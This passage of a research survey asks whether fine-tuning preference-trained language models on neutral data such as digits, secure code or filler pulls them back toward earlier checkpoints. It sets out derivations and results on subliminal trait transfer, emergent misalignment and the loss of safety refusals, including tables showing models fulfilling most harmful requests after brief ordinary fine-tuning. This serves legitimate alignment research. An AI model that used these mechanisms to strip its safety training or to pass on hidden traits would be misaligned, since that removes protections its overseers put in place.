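The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues measures behavior closer to a trained safeguard. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B, with 10,000 examples per student and five seeds, and tested preferences for actors and politicians as well as animals. A second model sorted the answers into valid ones, refusals and everything else. When asked for a favorite politician, Qwen declined to state a preference in about 20–25% of its replies, and control students declined about as often. Students of teachers with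 a favorite politician declined less often and named that politician instead.

This is probably the most informative null result on digits. Reluctance to discuss politicians is the sort of caution that late training gives a chat model, and a rate of 20–25% could visibly rise or fall. But Qwen's developers may have taught this reluctance during SFT, in which case even complete reversion to the SFT checkpoint would preserve it. Declining to pick a favorite politician is also a milder habit than refusing to help with a crime.

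The form of Qwen's answers was just as stable. About 99% of its replies to the animal questions were valid both before training and after control training, compared with about 50% in students of animal-loving teachers. Control training on digits therefore does not always make a model answer everything with digits.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) extend the controls beyond numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct students on lists of colors, names, chemical elements, instruments or minerals, on reasoning about math or everyday questions, or on news summaries. For each of the eight tasks, they also trained controls on data from a teacher with a neutral system prompt, using 10,000 examples and five seeds. Animal preferences passed to students in all eight tasks, though not for every animal. On summaries, a preference for whales transferred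 almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. The controls show that training on lists or summaries did not itself cause the transmitted preference. They broaden the evidence about neutral data, but they measure only animal preference, not caution or manner.

Egan and colleagues found that students trained on written reasoning showed little of the teacher's preference under the usual questions, but more when the question ended with a request to reason first. A test can therefore miss a training effect when its prompts look unlike the training prompts, which matters for every null result here. A control student that seems unchanged in ordinary conversation might still behave differently when a question about politicians follows a list of numbers, so a thorough test would check both.

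### Random digits move models further

In another control, which gets little attention in their paper, Yanagisawa and colleagues trained the same five models on purely random numbers, again with 7,500 examples. The results differ sharply from those of training on the models' own digits. The table gives the probability, in percent, of naming the animal.

| Model and animal | Before training | After own digits | After random digits |
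|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, elephant | 25.52 | 25.48 | 12.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dog | 19.86 | 20.43 | 4.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B, raven | 18.18 | 18.85 | 13.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dragon | 15.87 | 16.53 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, dragon | 12.24 | 12.08 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, panda | 0.85 | 0.84 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, penguin | 1.70 | 1.64 | 4.84 |

Across all 60 cases, the average absolute change was about 0.14 points after training on a model's own digits and about 1.7 points after training on random ones, twelve times as much. Training on random digits also flattened the models' preferences, moving some probability from their favorite animals to ones they had rarely named. The animal's probability fell in all ten cases where it started at 10% or more, and rose in 22 of the 25 where it started below 1%.

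This is the clearest evidence that meaningless data can change unrelated behavior in a consistent direction. Many kinds of disturbance might flatten a model's preferences among animals, but someone could easily mistake this drift for reversion if an earlier checkpoint had milder preferences. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not measure an earlier checkpoint. The base models for Qwen2.5 are public, so that comparison would be easy to make.

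Some of the fall could also come from replies that no longer begin with a listed animal. The twelve animals together accounted for about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's probability before training on random digits and about 43% afterwards. The other 23 points went to different openings, which could be unlisted animals, a sentence such as "My favorite animal is", or a number.

The two kinds of digits probably have different effects because random digits leave the model more to learn than digits it generated itself. A model already assigns the right probabilities to text sampled from itself, so training on that text should change it little. But models do not generate random numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues plotted the numbers that Qwen generated and found clear peaks, mostly at runs of consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. The model has to unlearn such patterns to fit truly random data.

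Fraser and colleagues saw the same ordering with instruction data. A model trained on its own answers kept far more of its refusals than one trained on the original answers. The two experiments share no data and measure different behaviors, so their agreement is some evidence for the pattern. Different kinds of training on digits may have different effects.

Reasoning traces fit this account as well. In another control, Yanagisawa and colleagues trained each model on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, discarding those with wrong answers. This filter makes the data different from what the model would normally write. The models did learn from it, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 43.2% to 61.3%. Its probability of naming the dog fell from 19.86% to 11.01%, whereas training on its own digits had barely changed that figure. The average change over all animals and models was only −0.17 points,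 so the mean again obscures individual shifts. The two controls also used different adapter sizes and amounts of data, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the filter alone.

### Secure code leaves some models intact and derails others

The best controls for code come from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated the effect by training models to write insecure code, and built a matching dataset of secure code as a control. As Kaplan notes, even insecure code had little effect when the conversation included an educational reason for it, so training on code alone was evidently not enough to cause misalignment.

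In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned larger and newer models on both datasets. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. These are the results for secure code.

| Model | Alignment before | Alignment after | Coherence before | Coherence after |
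|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 98.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7 | 79.2 | 96.0 | 28.1 |

After training on secure code, the two GPT models kept their alignment scores, and GPT-4o's rose slightly. The three open models lost between 5 and 11 points. The coherence scores suggest that these losses reflect less coherent answers rather than eroded values, since the alignment rating of a half-coherent answer doesn't measure much about values. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered most of the questions with code after training on either dataset, so Costa and Vicente left it out of their main analysis. Qwen3's coherence fell by more than half, and it was lower after secure code than after insecure code (45.6 against 51.2), so harmful content can't be the cause.

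The GPT models had full-weight training through OpenAI's service, while the other models were trained with rank-32 LoRA adapters at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. The GPT models' apparent resilience could therefore come from the models, the training settings or both.

Fine-tuning can change a model even when its alignment score stays stable. In their main experiment, Costa and Vicente had the models play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and rate each of 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 ten times per character. They measured robustness as the inverse of the average standard deviation between repeated answers. After fine-tuning on secure code, robustness fell by 60% on average across the GPT and Qwen models, which means that repeated answers varied about two and a half times as much. Most of the unstable answers moved by only one point.

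GPT-4o also gave more extreme ratings after training on secure code, choosing 0 or 5 for 48% of them, up from 19% before training. On a personality questionnaire, extreme answers did not become more common (29.8% before, 27.1% after), but the answers were again unstable, with a 57% loss of robustness. The model could still follow the instructions. In a control task with the same answer format, it correctly looked up a number in a short table 300 times out of 300.

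Secure-code training left GPT-4o's average alignment unchanged but made its in-character answers much less repeatable. This is drift with no sign of reversion, and researchers who sampled each question only once could easily have mistaken it for noise. Nobody knows whether an SFT checkpoint of GPT-4o would be similarly unstable, because OpenAI has not published one.

Secure code is not perfectly empty either. Training on many examples of careful, competent help mildly teaches a model to be a good assistant, which might explain GPT-4o's small gain. Routine code of no particular quality would be a stricter control.

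### Filler has left traces only in the weights

The evidence on filler text is even thinner, because the most relevant comparison measured changes in weights rather than in preference-trained behavior. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* trained two small base models on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with each document's words shuffled. Shuffling preserves word frequencies but leaves almost no structure to learn, so the result is close to pure filler. All parameters were trainable, and the number of training tokens was the same for all four kinds of text.

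Fine-tuning adds an update matrix $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix. One can split such a matrix into independent directions, each with a strength $\sigma_i$ (its singular value), and ask what share of the total the strongest direction holds:

$$p_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

The higher $p_1$ is, the more the weight change from training is concentrated in one direction instead of spread out. The values below are averages over the matrices in each model.

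| Training text | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia with shuffled words | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| Random matrix, for comparison | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Shuffled text, the least meaningful of the training data, produced the most concentrated change in the weights, so the effect of meaningless data is evidently not just random. The paper does not explain why. One possible explanation is that shuffled text mainly trains the model to favor common words, but the strongest directions of the code and instruction updates also aligned with word frequency in the later layers, so this alone does not set shuffled text apart.

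As with shuffled text, a model can learn the overall frequencies of random digits but can't predict which digit comes next. If training on digits also pushes the weights mainly in one direction, that might help explain why it shifted animal preferences so consistently. Nobody has compared the two kinds of data directly.

Random changes to the weights would do a different kind of harm. The same paper added a random matrix to each weight matrix in the instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B, as large as the change that post-training had made to that matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.5% to 11.9%. The control students and secure-code models in the earlier experiments show no such general collapse of ability, even where their answers became unstable or turned into code.

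The updates from different kinds of text also partly overlapped. The paper compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of updates on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated directions score 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs on different kinds of text scored 0.20 to 0.22 in Qwen and 0.12 to 0.13 in SmolLM2. Two runs on the same kind of text scored higher, at 0.26 to 0.32 in Qwen and 0.34 to 0.51 in SmolLM2. Part of the change to the weights is therefore the same whatever the text, as one would expect if digits, code and filler all caused a similar drift.

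That overlap is not evidence of reversion. The measure ignores sign, so two updates that push the weights in exactly opposite ways along the same directions would count as identical. The experiment also started from base models, which have no preference-trained behavior to lose.

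## Why it matters which model wrote the digits

In the control runs above, training a model on its own digits left its animal preferences almost unchanged, while training it on random digits flattened them. A short derivation predicts the first result. It also predicts that training on digits from an earlier checkpoint should move a model back toward that checkpoint, at least in its weights. No experiment has tested this second prediction directly, so the evidence comes from toy networks, implanted animal preferences and control arms.

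### Digits from the model itself

Suppose the DPO checkpoint, with weights $\theta$, writes continuations $y$ to digit prompts $x$ and then trains on them. If the samples follow its own distribution exactly, the first SFT step points on average in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

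The model's probabilities sum to one whatever its weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero. By chance, some numbers appear in a batch more often than the model predicts and others less often, but these deviations push the weights in opposite directions and cancel over many batches. A single batch still moves the model, but in no preferred direction, so the training doesn't pull it toward the SFT checkpoint.

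After the first step the model has moved, while the digits still come from the original weights $\theta_0$. The expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(\pi_{\theta_0})+\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the original distribution, a constant. The KL term is smallest at $\theta_0$, so fresh batches push the digit probabilities back to where they started. They do not protect other behavior in the same way, since many settings of the weights fit the digits equally well.

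All of this requires exact samples, and several common choices, such as a low sampling temperature, make them inexact. Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces each next-token probability $p_k$ with one proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. If the model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 produces them 84.5% and 15.5% of the time, and training on the result raises the probability the model gives the first.

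Such settings can matter a great deal. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to about 10,000 programming problems with altered temperature and truncation, then trained them on those solutions without checking whether any were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing only the original model's temperature never raised its score above 43.5%. The training data and the test were both about code, so the result shows the strength of the signal but gives little evidence about unrelated behavior.

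Filtering has an equally simple effect. If the experimenter keeps only continuations in some set $K$, such as correctly formatted lists, the average first step becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in K\big]=\nabla_\theta\log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(y\in K\mid x).$$

This is the gradient of the model's chance of passing the filter, so on average the step raises that chance. When nearly every continuation already passes, the push is normally weak because there is little to gain. In one comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, only 17–61% of the number lists from six small fine-tuned teachers passed. The same formula fits the earlier control, in which models became more accurate after training on their own correct math solutions.

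Repeated passes over a finite sample also prevent the cancellation. If each prompt comes with one sampled answer, the best fit to the data gives that answer a probability of one, even if the model originally spread its probability over many answers. Each batch is new during the first pass, but by the second pass the weights already depend on the answers being reused.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured how much these choices contribute. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. The standard version made two passes over the answers and used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.95. The table shows how much of the entropy of the model's answers remained from one round to the next.

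| Training on the model's own answers | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling (one seed) | about 100% |

The third and fourth rows use the same number of training steps, so repetition does more harm than the extra training alone would. Entropy stayed flat with one pass over exact samples, as the derivation predicts.

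The model in the last row still changed, even though its entropy stayed flat. By the end, its confidence on multiple-choice questions unrelated to the training data was 7.3 points below its accuracy, whereas Sumit and colleagues had calibrated the two to match at the start. A model can therefore keep its output distribution on the training prompts and still change on other prompts.

### Digits from an earlier checkpoint

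Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student and its teacher share the same initialization, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The theorem doesn't cover large steps or any steps after the first.

In the published theorem's setup, the student is at the shared starting point and the teacher has moved away from it. In reversion, the student is the model that moved, and the teacher is the SFT checkpoint it came from. The following derivation extends the idea to reversion and is not part of the published theorem.

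Let $\delta=\theta_{\text{early}}-\theta$ be the direction in weight space from the DPO checkpoint back to the SFT checkpoint, and write $g=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If the two checkpoints are close, then

$$\pi_{\text{early}}(y\mid x)\approx\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,(1+g\cdot\delta).$$

Training on exact samples from the SFT checkpoint minimizes the KL divergence from its digit distribution, by the same identity as before. The average first step, with learning rate $\eta$, is

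$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{early}}}[g]\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[g]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[g\,g^{\top}]\,\delta=\eta F\delta,$$

with all averages also taken over the digit prompts. The first term vanishes because it is the zero gradient derived above. The matrix $F=\mathbb{E}[g\,g^{\top}]$ is the Fisher information matrix on the digit prompts, which measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the digits. The step's component along the way back is then

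$$\delta\cdot\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,\delta^{\top}F\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot\delta)^2\big]\ge 0.$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the step never points away from the SFT checkpoint. The average is zero only if moving along $\delta$ leaves the digit probabilities unchanged to first order.

The approximation is more plausible for the SFT checkpoint than for the base model, because preference training uses a small learning rate. The result also assumes plain gradient descent on all the weights. An adapter or an adaptive optimizer multiplies the step by another matrix, which can make the inner product negative.

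The weights can move back toward the SFT checkpoint without the behavior moving back too. Consider a model with two weights, where $\delta=(1,1)$ and only the first weight affects digits, so that $F$ has a single nonzero entry, 1, in its top left corner. The step is $\eta\,(1,0)$, which points partly toward the SFT checkpoint. If warmth depends only on the second weight, it stays the same. If the gradient of warmth is instead $(-1,3)$, a full return to the checkpoint would raise warmth by 2, but the digit step lowers it by $\eta$, moving it further from its level at the checkpoint.

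Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, ran an experiment much like this example, using ordinary neural networks as controls for quantum ones. Each network first learned to classify both handwritten digits and clothing. The teacher then trained further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped, while the student trained only to match the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. In a narrow fully connected network, the student made the trouser–sandal swap 41% as often as the teacher did. The swap transferred less in wider networks and essentially not at all in convolutional networks. Zhang and Chen explain these differences by how much of the relevant weight change is visible in the digit outputs, which is the role of $F$ above.

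Some evidence suggests that the pull survives beyond one step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a student classifier on images of pure noise to match three teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student still averaged 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, where chance is 10%. Its training gradient aligned with the gradient for classifying digits on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed this small shared component at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, yet the student matched the teacher's three outputs just as well, so it evidently didn't need the trait to fit its training data.

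*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* provides the closest language-model evidence. The researchers implanted an animal preference in the teacher and tested every teacher-student pairing of 13 checkpoints of the small model Pythia-160M, taken between steps 75,000 and 143,000. Transfer was roughly the product of how well the teacher checkpoint transmits and how readily the student checkpoint learns. Across 13 such grids of pairings, covering several models and animals, this product explained 85–97% of the variation in transfer.

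Both abilities grew during pretraining, but at different rates. In a second series, students matched the teacher's full next-token probabilities on text the students wrote. Teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference to much later students in all 33 grids, while late teachers passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000. Reversion needs an early teacher and a late student, so this asymmetry favors it. But the researchers had implanted the preferences, and an earlier checkpoint's own habits may be harder to pass on.

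A control in the same paper addresses that question more directly. Students trained on numbers from a different, unmodified checkpoint ended with almost the same probability of naming a dog as students trained on their own numbers. Across 56 pairs, the average difference was −0.1 percentage points, and the largest was 2.3 points, for numbers from step 85,000 and a student from step 143,000. This null result is weak evidence because the final model named a dog only about 1% of the time before any fine-tuning. If the earlier checkpoints did much the same, the two checkpoints in each pair barely differed to begin with.

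### Digits from a random generator or an unrelated model

A random number generator has no weights for a student to move toward, and an unrelated model does not share the student's initialization, so the theorem promises no pull toward any checkpoint. That does not rule out a return. For digits whose distribution $q$ is far from the model's own, the same first-order approximation gives

$$\delta\cdot\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log\pi_{\text{early}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

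The first step therefore tends to move the model back toward the SFT checkpoint if that checkpoint assigns the digits a higher probability than the DPO checkpoint does. Suppose preference training made the model overuse a few favorite numbers. Random digits would then push it back toward its earlier, flatter distribution, because that distribution is closer to theirs. An experimenter can check this before training by scoring the same digit file with both checkpoints. If the two scores are about equal and the earlier behavior still returns, the cause must lie in the model, for instance in an elasticity that makes it lose preference-trained behavior first.

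Experiments with unrelated teachers mostly agree with the theorem. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, however, influenced each other, and the researchers suspect that both came from the same checkpoint. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill also failed to transfer between different models. A Qwen teacher could count letters with 97.6% accuracy, and its answers to unrelated instructions improved letter counting in a student built from the same Qwen model. A student built from Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the original Nemotron.

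Shared initialization helps transfer but is not strictly necessary for it. In the Pythia experiments, 97% of students with a teacher built from the same model ended with a higher probability of the target animal than any control student, with a median gain of 35.3 points. When the two models differed in both initialization and the order of their pretraining data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee transfer begins but none that rule it out. Digits from an unrelated model are still a good control, but they are only approximately neutral.

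It is less clear what carries the signal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* replaced every number in a set of lists with an independent random draw, matching only how often the biased teacher began a list with each number. The new lists kept no order and no connection to the prompt, yet they retained 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia. When the researchers reassigned the frequencies to other numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons. Transfer therefore depended on which numbers the teacher used most, as well as how often it used them.

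In four one-billion-parameter OLMo models, the same replacement kept only 5–36% of the transfer. Earlier experiments on larger chat models also found that shuffling numbers across answers removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation that models the teacher as something like a random network, in which a small change to the output no longer traces back to a similar input. Shuffling would then destroy the signal, and only a student with the same initial weights could decode it. The Pythia results are hard to reconcile with this account. Perhaps small base models express a preference mostly through how often each number appears and larger chat models through the order of the numbers, but no experiment has varied size and chat training separately.

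In a study of reversion, this uncertainty means that a random generator set to the SFT checkpoint's number frequencies may not be neutral. It could reproduce part of any reversion the real digits cause.

### Transmission as a steering vector

The derivation for earlier checkpoints describes the process in terms of weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe it in terms of activations, the values that a network computes at each layer. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations, and the average shift is a steering vector. Adding this vector to a model without the prompt makes the model act much as if it had the prompt. The researchers claim that a student trained on numbers the teacher wrote learns a similar shift.

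To test this, Blank and colleagues compared the student's shift during training with the teacher's vector. The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily, but it stayed at about 0.1 in students trained on neutral numbers. Undoing the student's shift along its learned direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. One vector therefore explains most of the effect, though they acknowledge that it does not explain all of it in Qwen.

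The account also predicts which traits fail to transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the preference that students acquired from numbers correlated at 0.75 with the preference a vector could induce directly. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector induced no preference and the students acquired none. Students also learned random vectors with no meaning, which is another way a model's activations can move toward its teacher's without a recognizable trait appearing in its answers.

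Models seem able to detect traits in numbers written by related models. Steering an OLMo model with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen wrote under that trait. Between the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B, steering made the other version's numbers easier to predict. The chat version descends from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, so the two are related in much the same way as a DPO checkpoint and its predecessor.

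Nobody has applied this method to preference training, but the experiment would be simple. It would subtract the DPO checkpoint's activations on the digit prompts from the SFT checkpoint's, average the differences, and add the result to the DPO checkpoint's activations. If the DPO checkpoint's answers become less warm, training on digits from the SFT checkpoint could plausibly cause the same shift. A general tone seems more likely to change this way than a conditional habit, such as granting harmful requests only when they come with a formatting instruction, because the same shift applies to every prompt.

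### Same prompts, different authors

Researchers could decide between two accounts of reversion by training a separate copy of one DPO checkpoint on each of the four versions of the digits recommended earlier, and another copy on digits from the base model. The two accounts predict different results.

| Author of the digits | If digits pull a model toward their author | If preference-trained behavior gives way under any training |
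|---|---|---|
| The DPO checkpoint itself | Hardly any change | Hardly any change |
| Its SFT checkpoint | Toward the SFT checkpoint | Toward the SFT checkpoint |
| Its base model | Toward the base model | Toward the SFT checkpoint |
| An unrelated model | No consistent direction | Toward the SFT checkpoint |
| A random generator | No consistent direction | Toward the SFT checkpoint |

Every model that writes digits should receive the same prompts and use the same format, with exact sampling and a single pass of training. In Pythia, deleting the random example numbers from the students' training prompts roughly halved transfer, although those numbers carried no information about the trait. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for wolves weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing, so the test should use both the training system prompt and a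 different one.

Random digits leave a model more to learn, so comparing students after equal numbers of steps would favor the random generator. It would be fairer to compare them once their digit probabilities have moved equally far from the starting point. If authorship matters, the students of the SFT checkpoint should then have regained more of that checkpoint's behavior than the students of the random generator; otherwise, both groups should have regained the same amount.

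## Why preference-trained behavior may give way first

If training on random digits moved a model back toward its SFT checkpoint, the cause would probably be how preference training had changed the model. Models may best retain what they learned from the most data. Late training may also change only the first words of a response, or hide older behavior without removing it, or its effects may depend on a few fragile directions in the weights. Nearly all the evidence for these ideas comes from training on meaningful data, some of which directly opposes the trained behavior, so the implications for random digits are not obvious.

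### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a language model to a set of springs, stiff where it learned from a lot of data and soft where it learned from little. They treat the model as a compression program. A text with probability $p$ under the model takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so minimizing the training loss also minimizes the compressed file size. When a model of limited size has to compress several datasets, it does best by favoring the largest.

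Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller set of new data. Write $\gamma_i$ for a normalized compression rate, which rises as the model fits dataset $i$ less well. The theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}\gg 1,\quad l=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}\ll 1,$$

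where $\Theta$ means equality up to a constant factor. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, new data worsens the fit to the alignment set roughly 10,000 times as fast.

The theorem doesn't require the new data to oppose the alignment, but it applies to fine-tuning on random digits only by analogy. It assumes that each dataset has a few very common responses and a long tail of rare ones, which isn't true of uniformly random digits. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, while in real fine-tuning the loss covers only the new data, so the model isn't rewarded for fitting the pretraining data.

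The experiments test two parts of elasticity, one of which is resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. To measure resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during one pass of SFT and trained each on answers that another had written. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on the instruction dataset Alpaca. However, this loss is the sum of the answers' entropy and the divergence between the two models, so it may have been lower simply because the earlier checkpoint's answers were more predictable.

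Rebound is the tendency of a more heavily aligned model to return faster to its pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster before leveling off and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

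These experiments all show rebound when the later data teaches the opposite of the first stage. Training on digits doesn't teach a model an opposing behavior the way training on negative reviews does. The alignment stage also used SFT, so the experiments provide little evidence about preference training in particular.

If elasticity applies to training on digits, it predicts that the model will move back toward the base model, quickly at first and then more slowly. It gives little reason to expect the model to stop at the SFT checkpoint. OLMo 2 7B's SFT set was only about 2.6 times as large as its preference set, while its pretraining data was vastly larger than either. Judging by size alone, SFT behavior should be almost as fragile as preference-trained behavior. Relearning the lost behavior should also be as hard as learning it the first time. If training on digits removed what preference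 training added but left SFT behavior intact, that would count against elasticity.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* shows how far a model can revert after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers gave two finished chat models extra safety training by SFT, then trained all their weights on 100 random Alpaca examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model and number of extra safety examples | Before safety training | After safety training | After 100 Alpaca examples |
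|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 | 6.2 | 0 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 10,000 | 6.2 | 0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | 7.3 | 0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, about 10,000 | 7.3 | 0 | 67.5 |

The models lost the effects of the extra safety training and most of the refusals that their developers had instilled earlier, so none stopped near the checkpoint from before the extra training. This is consistent with models reverting toward the base model rather than losing one stage of training at a time. It does not prove elasticity, because learned compliance or general damage would look the same, as in the school-math experiment.

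### The rebound term in alignment dynamics

Huang and colleagues derive rebound from the gradient step itself. A simplified version of their equation considers only the first token of a response. Let $s$ be the probability that the model gives an aligned response, such as a refusal. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the distribution of first tokens among its aligned responses, $\mathbf{b}$ the distribution among its other responses, and $\mathbf{p}$ the distribution in the new training data. If aligned and other responses never start with the same token, and training on one prompt affects every prompt equally, one SFT step changes $s$ by about

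$$\Delta s \approx \eta\, s(1-s)\Big[\underbrace{-\,s\,\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2+(1-s)\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2}_{\text{rebound}}+\underbrace{(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{p}}_{\text{driving}}\Big].$$

The driving term is positive when the new data resembles aligned responses and negative when it resembles the others. The rebound term depends only on the model. The sum of the squared probabilities, $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2$, equals 1 if every aligned response starts with the same token and 0.1 if ten first tokens are equally common.

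Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, its other responses have ten equally common openings, and the new data contains none of the tokens that open either kind of response. With a single refusal opening, the bracket is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. With ten equally common refusal openings, it is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$, so the model with a single opening loses its refusals about eleven times as fast.

Rebound is therefore stronger when the data that taught the aligned behavior is less diverse. This does not mean that fine-tuning on digits is dangerous because digits are monotonous. If anything, it suggests that formulaic refusals should give way more easily than a warm manner learned from varied responses.

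To test this, Huang and colleagues trained the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. They then trained the resulting models on unsafe answers or on Alpaca. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even with Alpaca. Alpaca has nothing to do with safety, so this is the test of rebound that comes closest to using empty data. But the researchers had trained the base models on the same Alpaca data before the safety stage, to teach them to follow instructions. The later Alpaca training therefore repeated data the models had already seen, which could return them to their earlier behavior without any rebound.

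For digits, the assumption that training affects every prompt equally is the weak point. The full equation has a matrix $K$ that measures how far a change at a training prompt carries over to a test prompt. Its rebound term also contains the model's current prediction at the training prompt, here called $\mathbf{q}$. Adding the two terms for one pair of prompts gives

$$\text{rebound}+\text{driving} = (\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})^{\top}K\,(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q}).$$

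If the model wrote the digits itself, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are equal on average and the two terms cancel, however narrow the alignment data was. This fits the control students, whose answers barely changed. At a digit prompt, the model already predicts digits, so $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ cover much the same tokens even if another source wrote the digits. Most of the rebound then cancels, although Huang and colleagues expect unrelated data to leave mostly the rebound term. The remainder depends on $K$, and the equation doesn't imply that it points toward an earlier checkpoint.

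As with the animal preferences, the factor $s(1-s)$ is small near 100%, so a decline from a high refusal rate should start slowly and then accelerate. Recovery should be quick. When Huang and colleagues returned models to their original score and then repeated the first training, the models that had received more of that training the first time relearned faster. Elasticity does not explain this lasting effect. A consistent return after one pass over exact samples of a model's own digits would contradict the equation, at least while its first-order approximation holds. The derivation assumes that $K$ stays fairly stable, and the experiments cover SFT on base models, so the derivation and the experimental results may not apply to DPO.

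### The first words of a response

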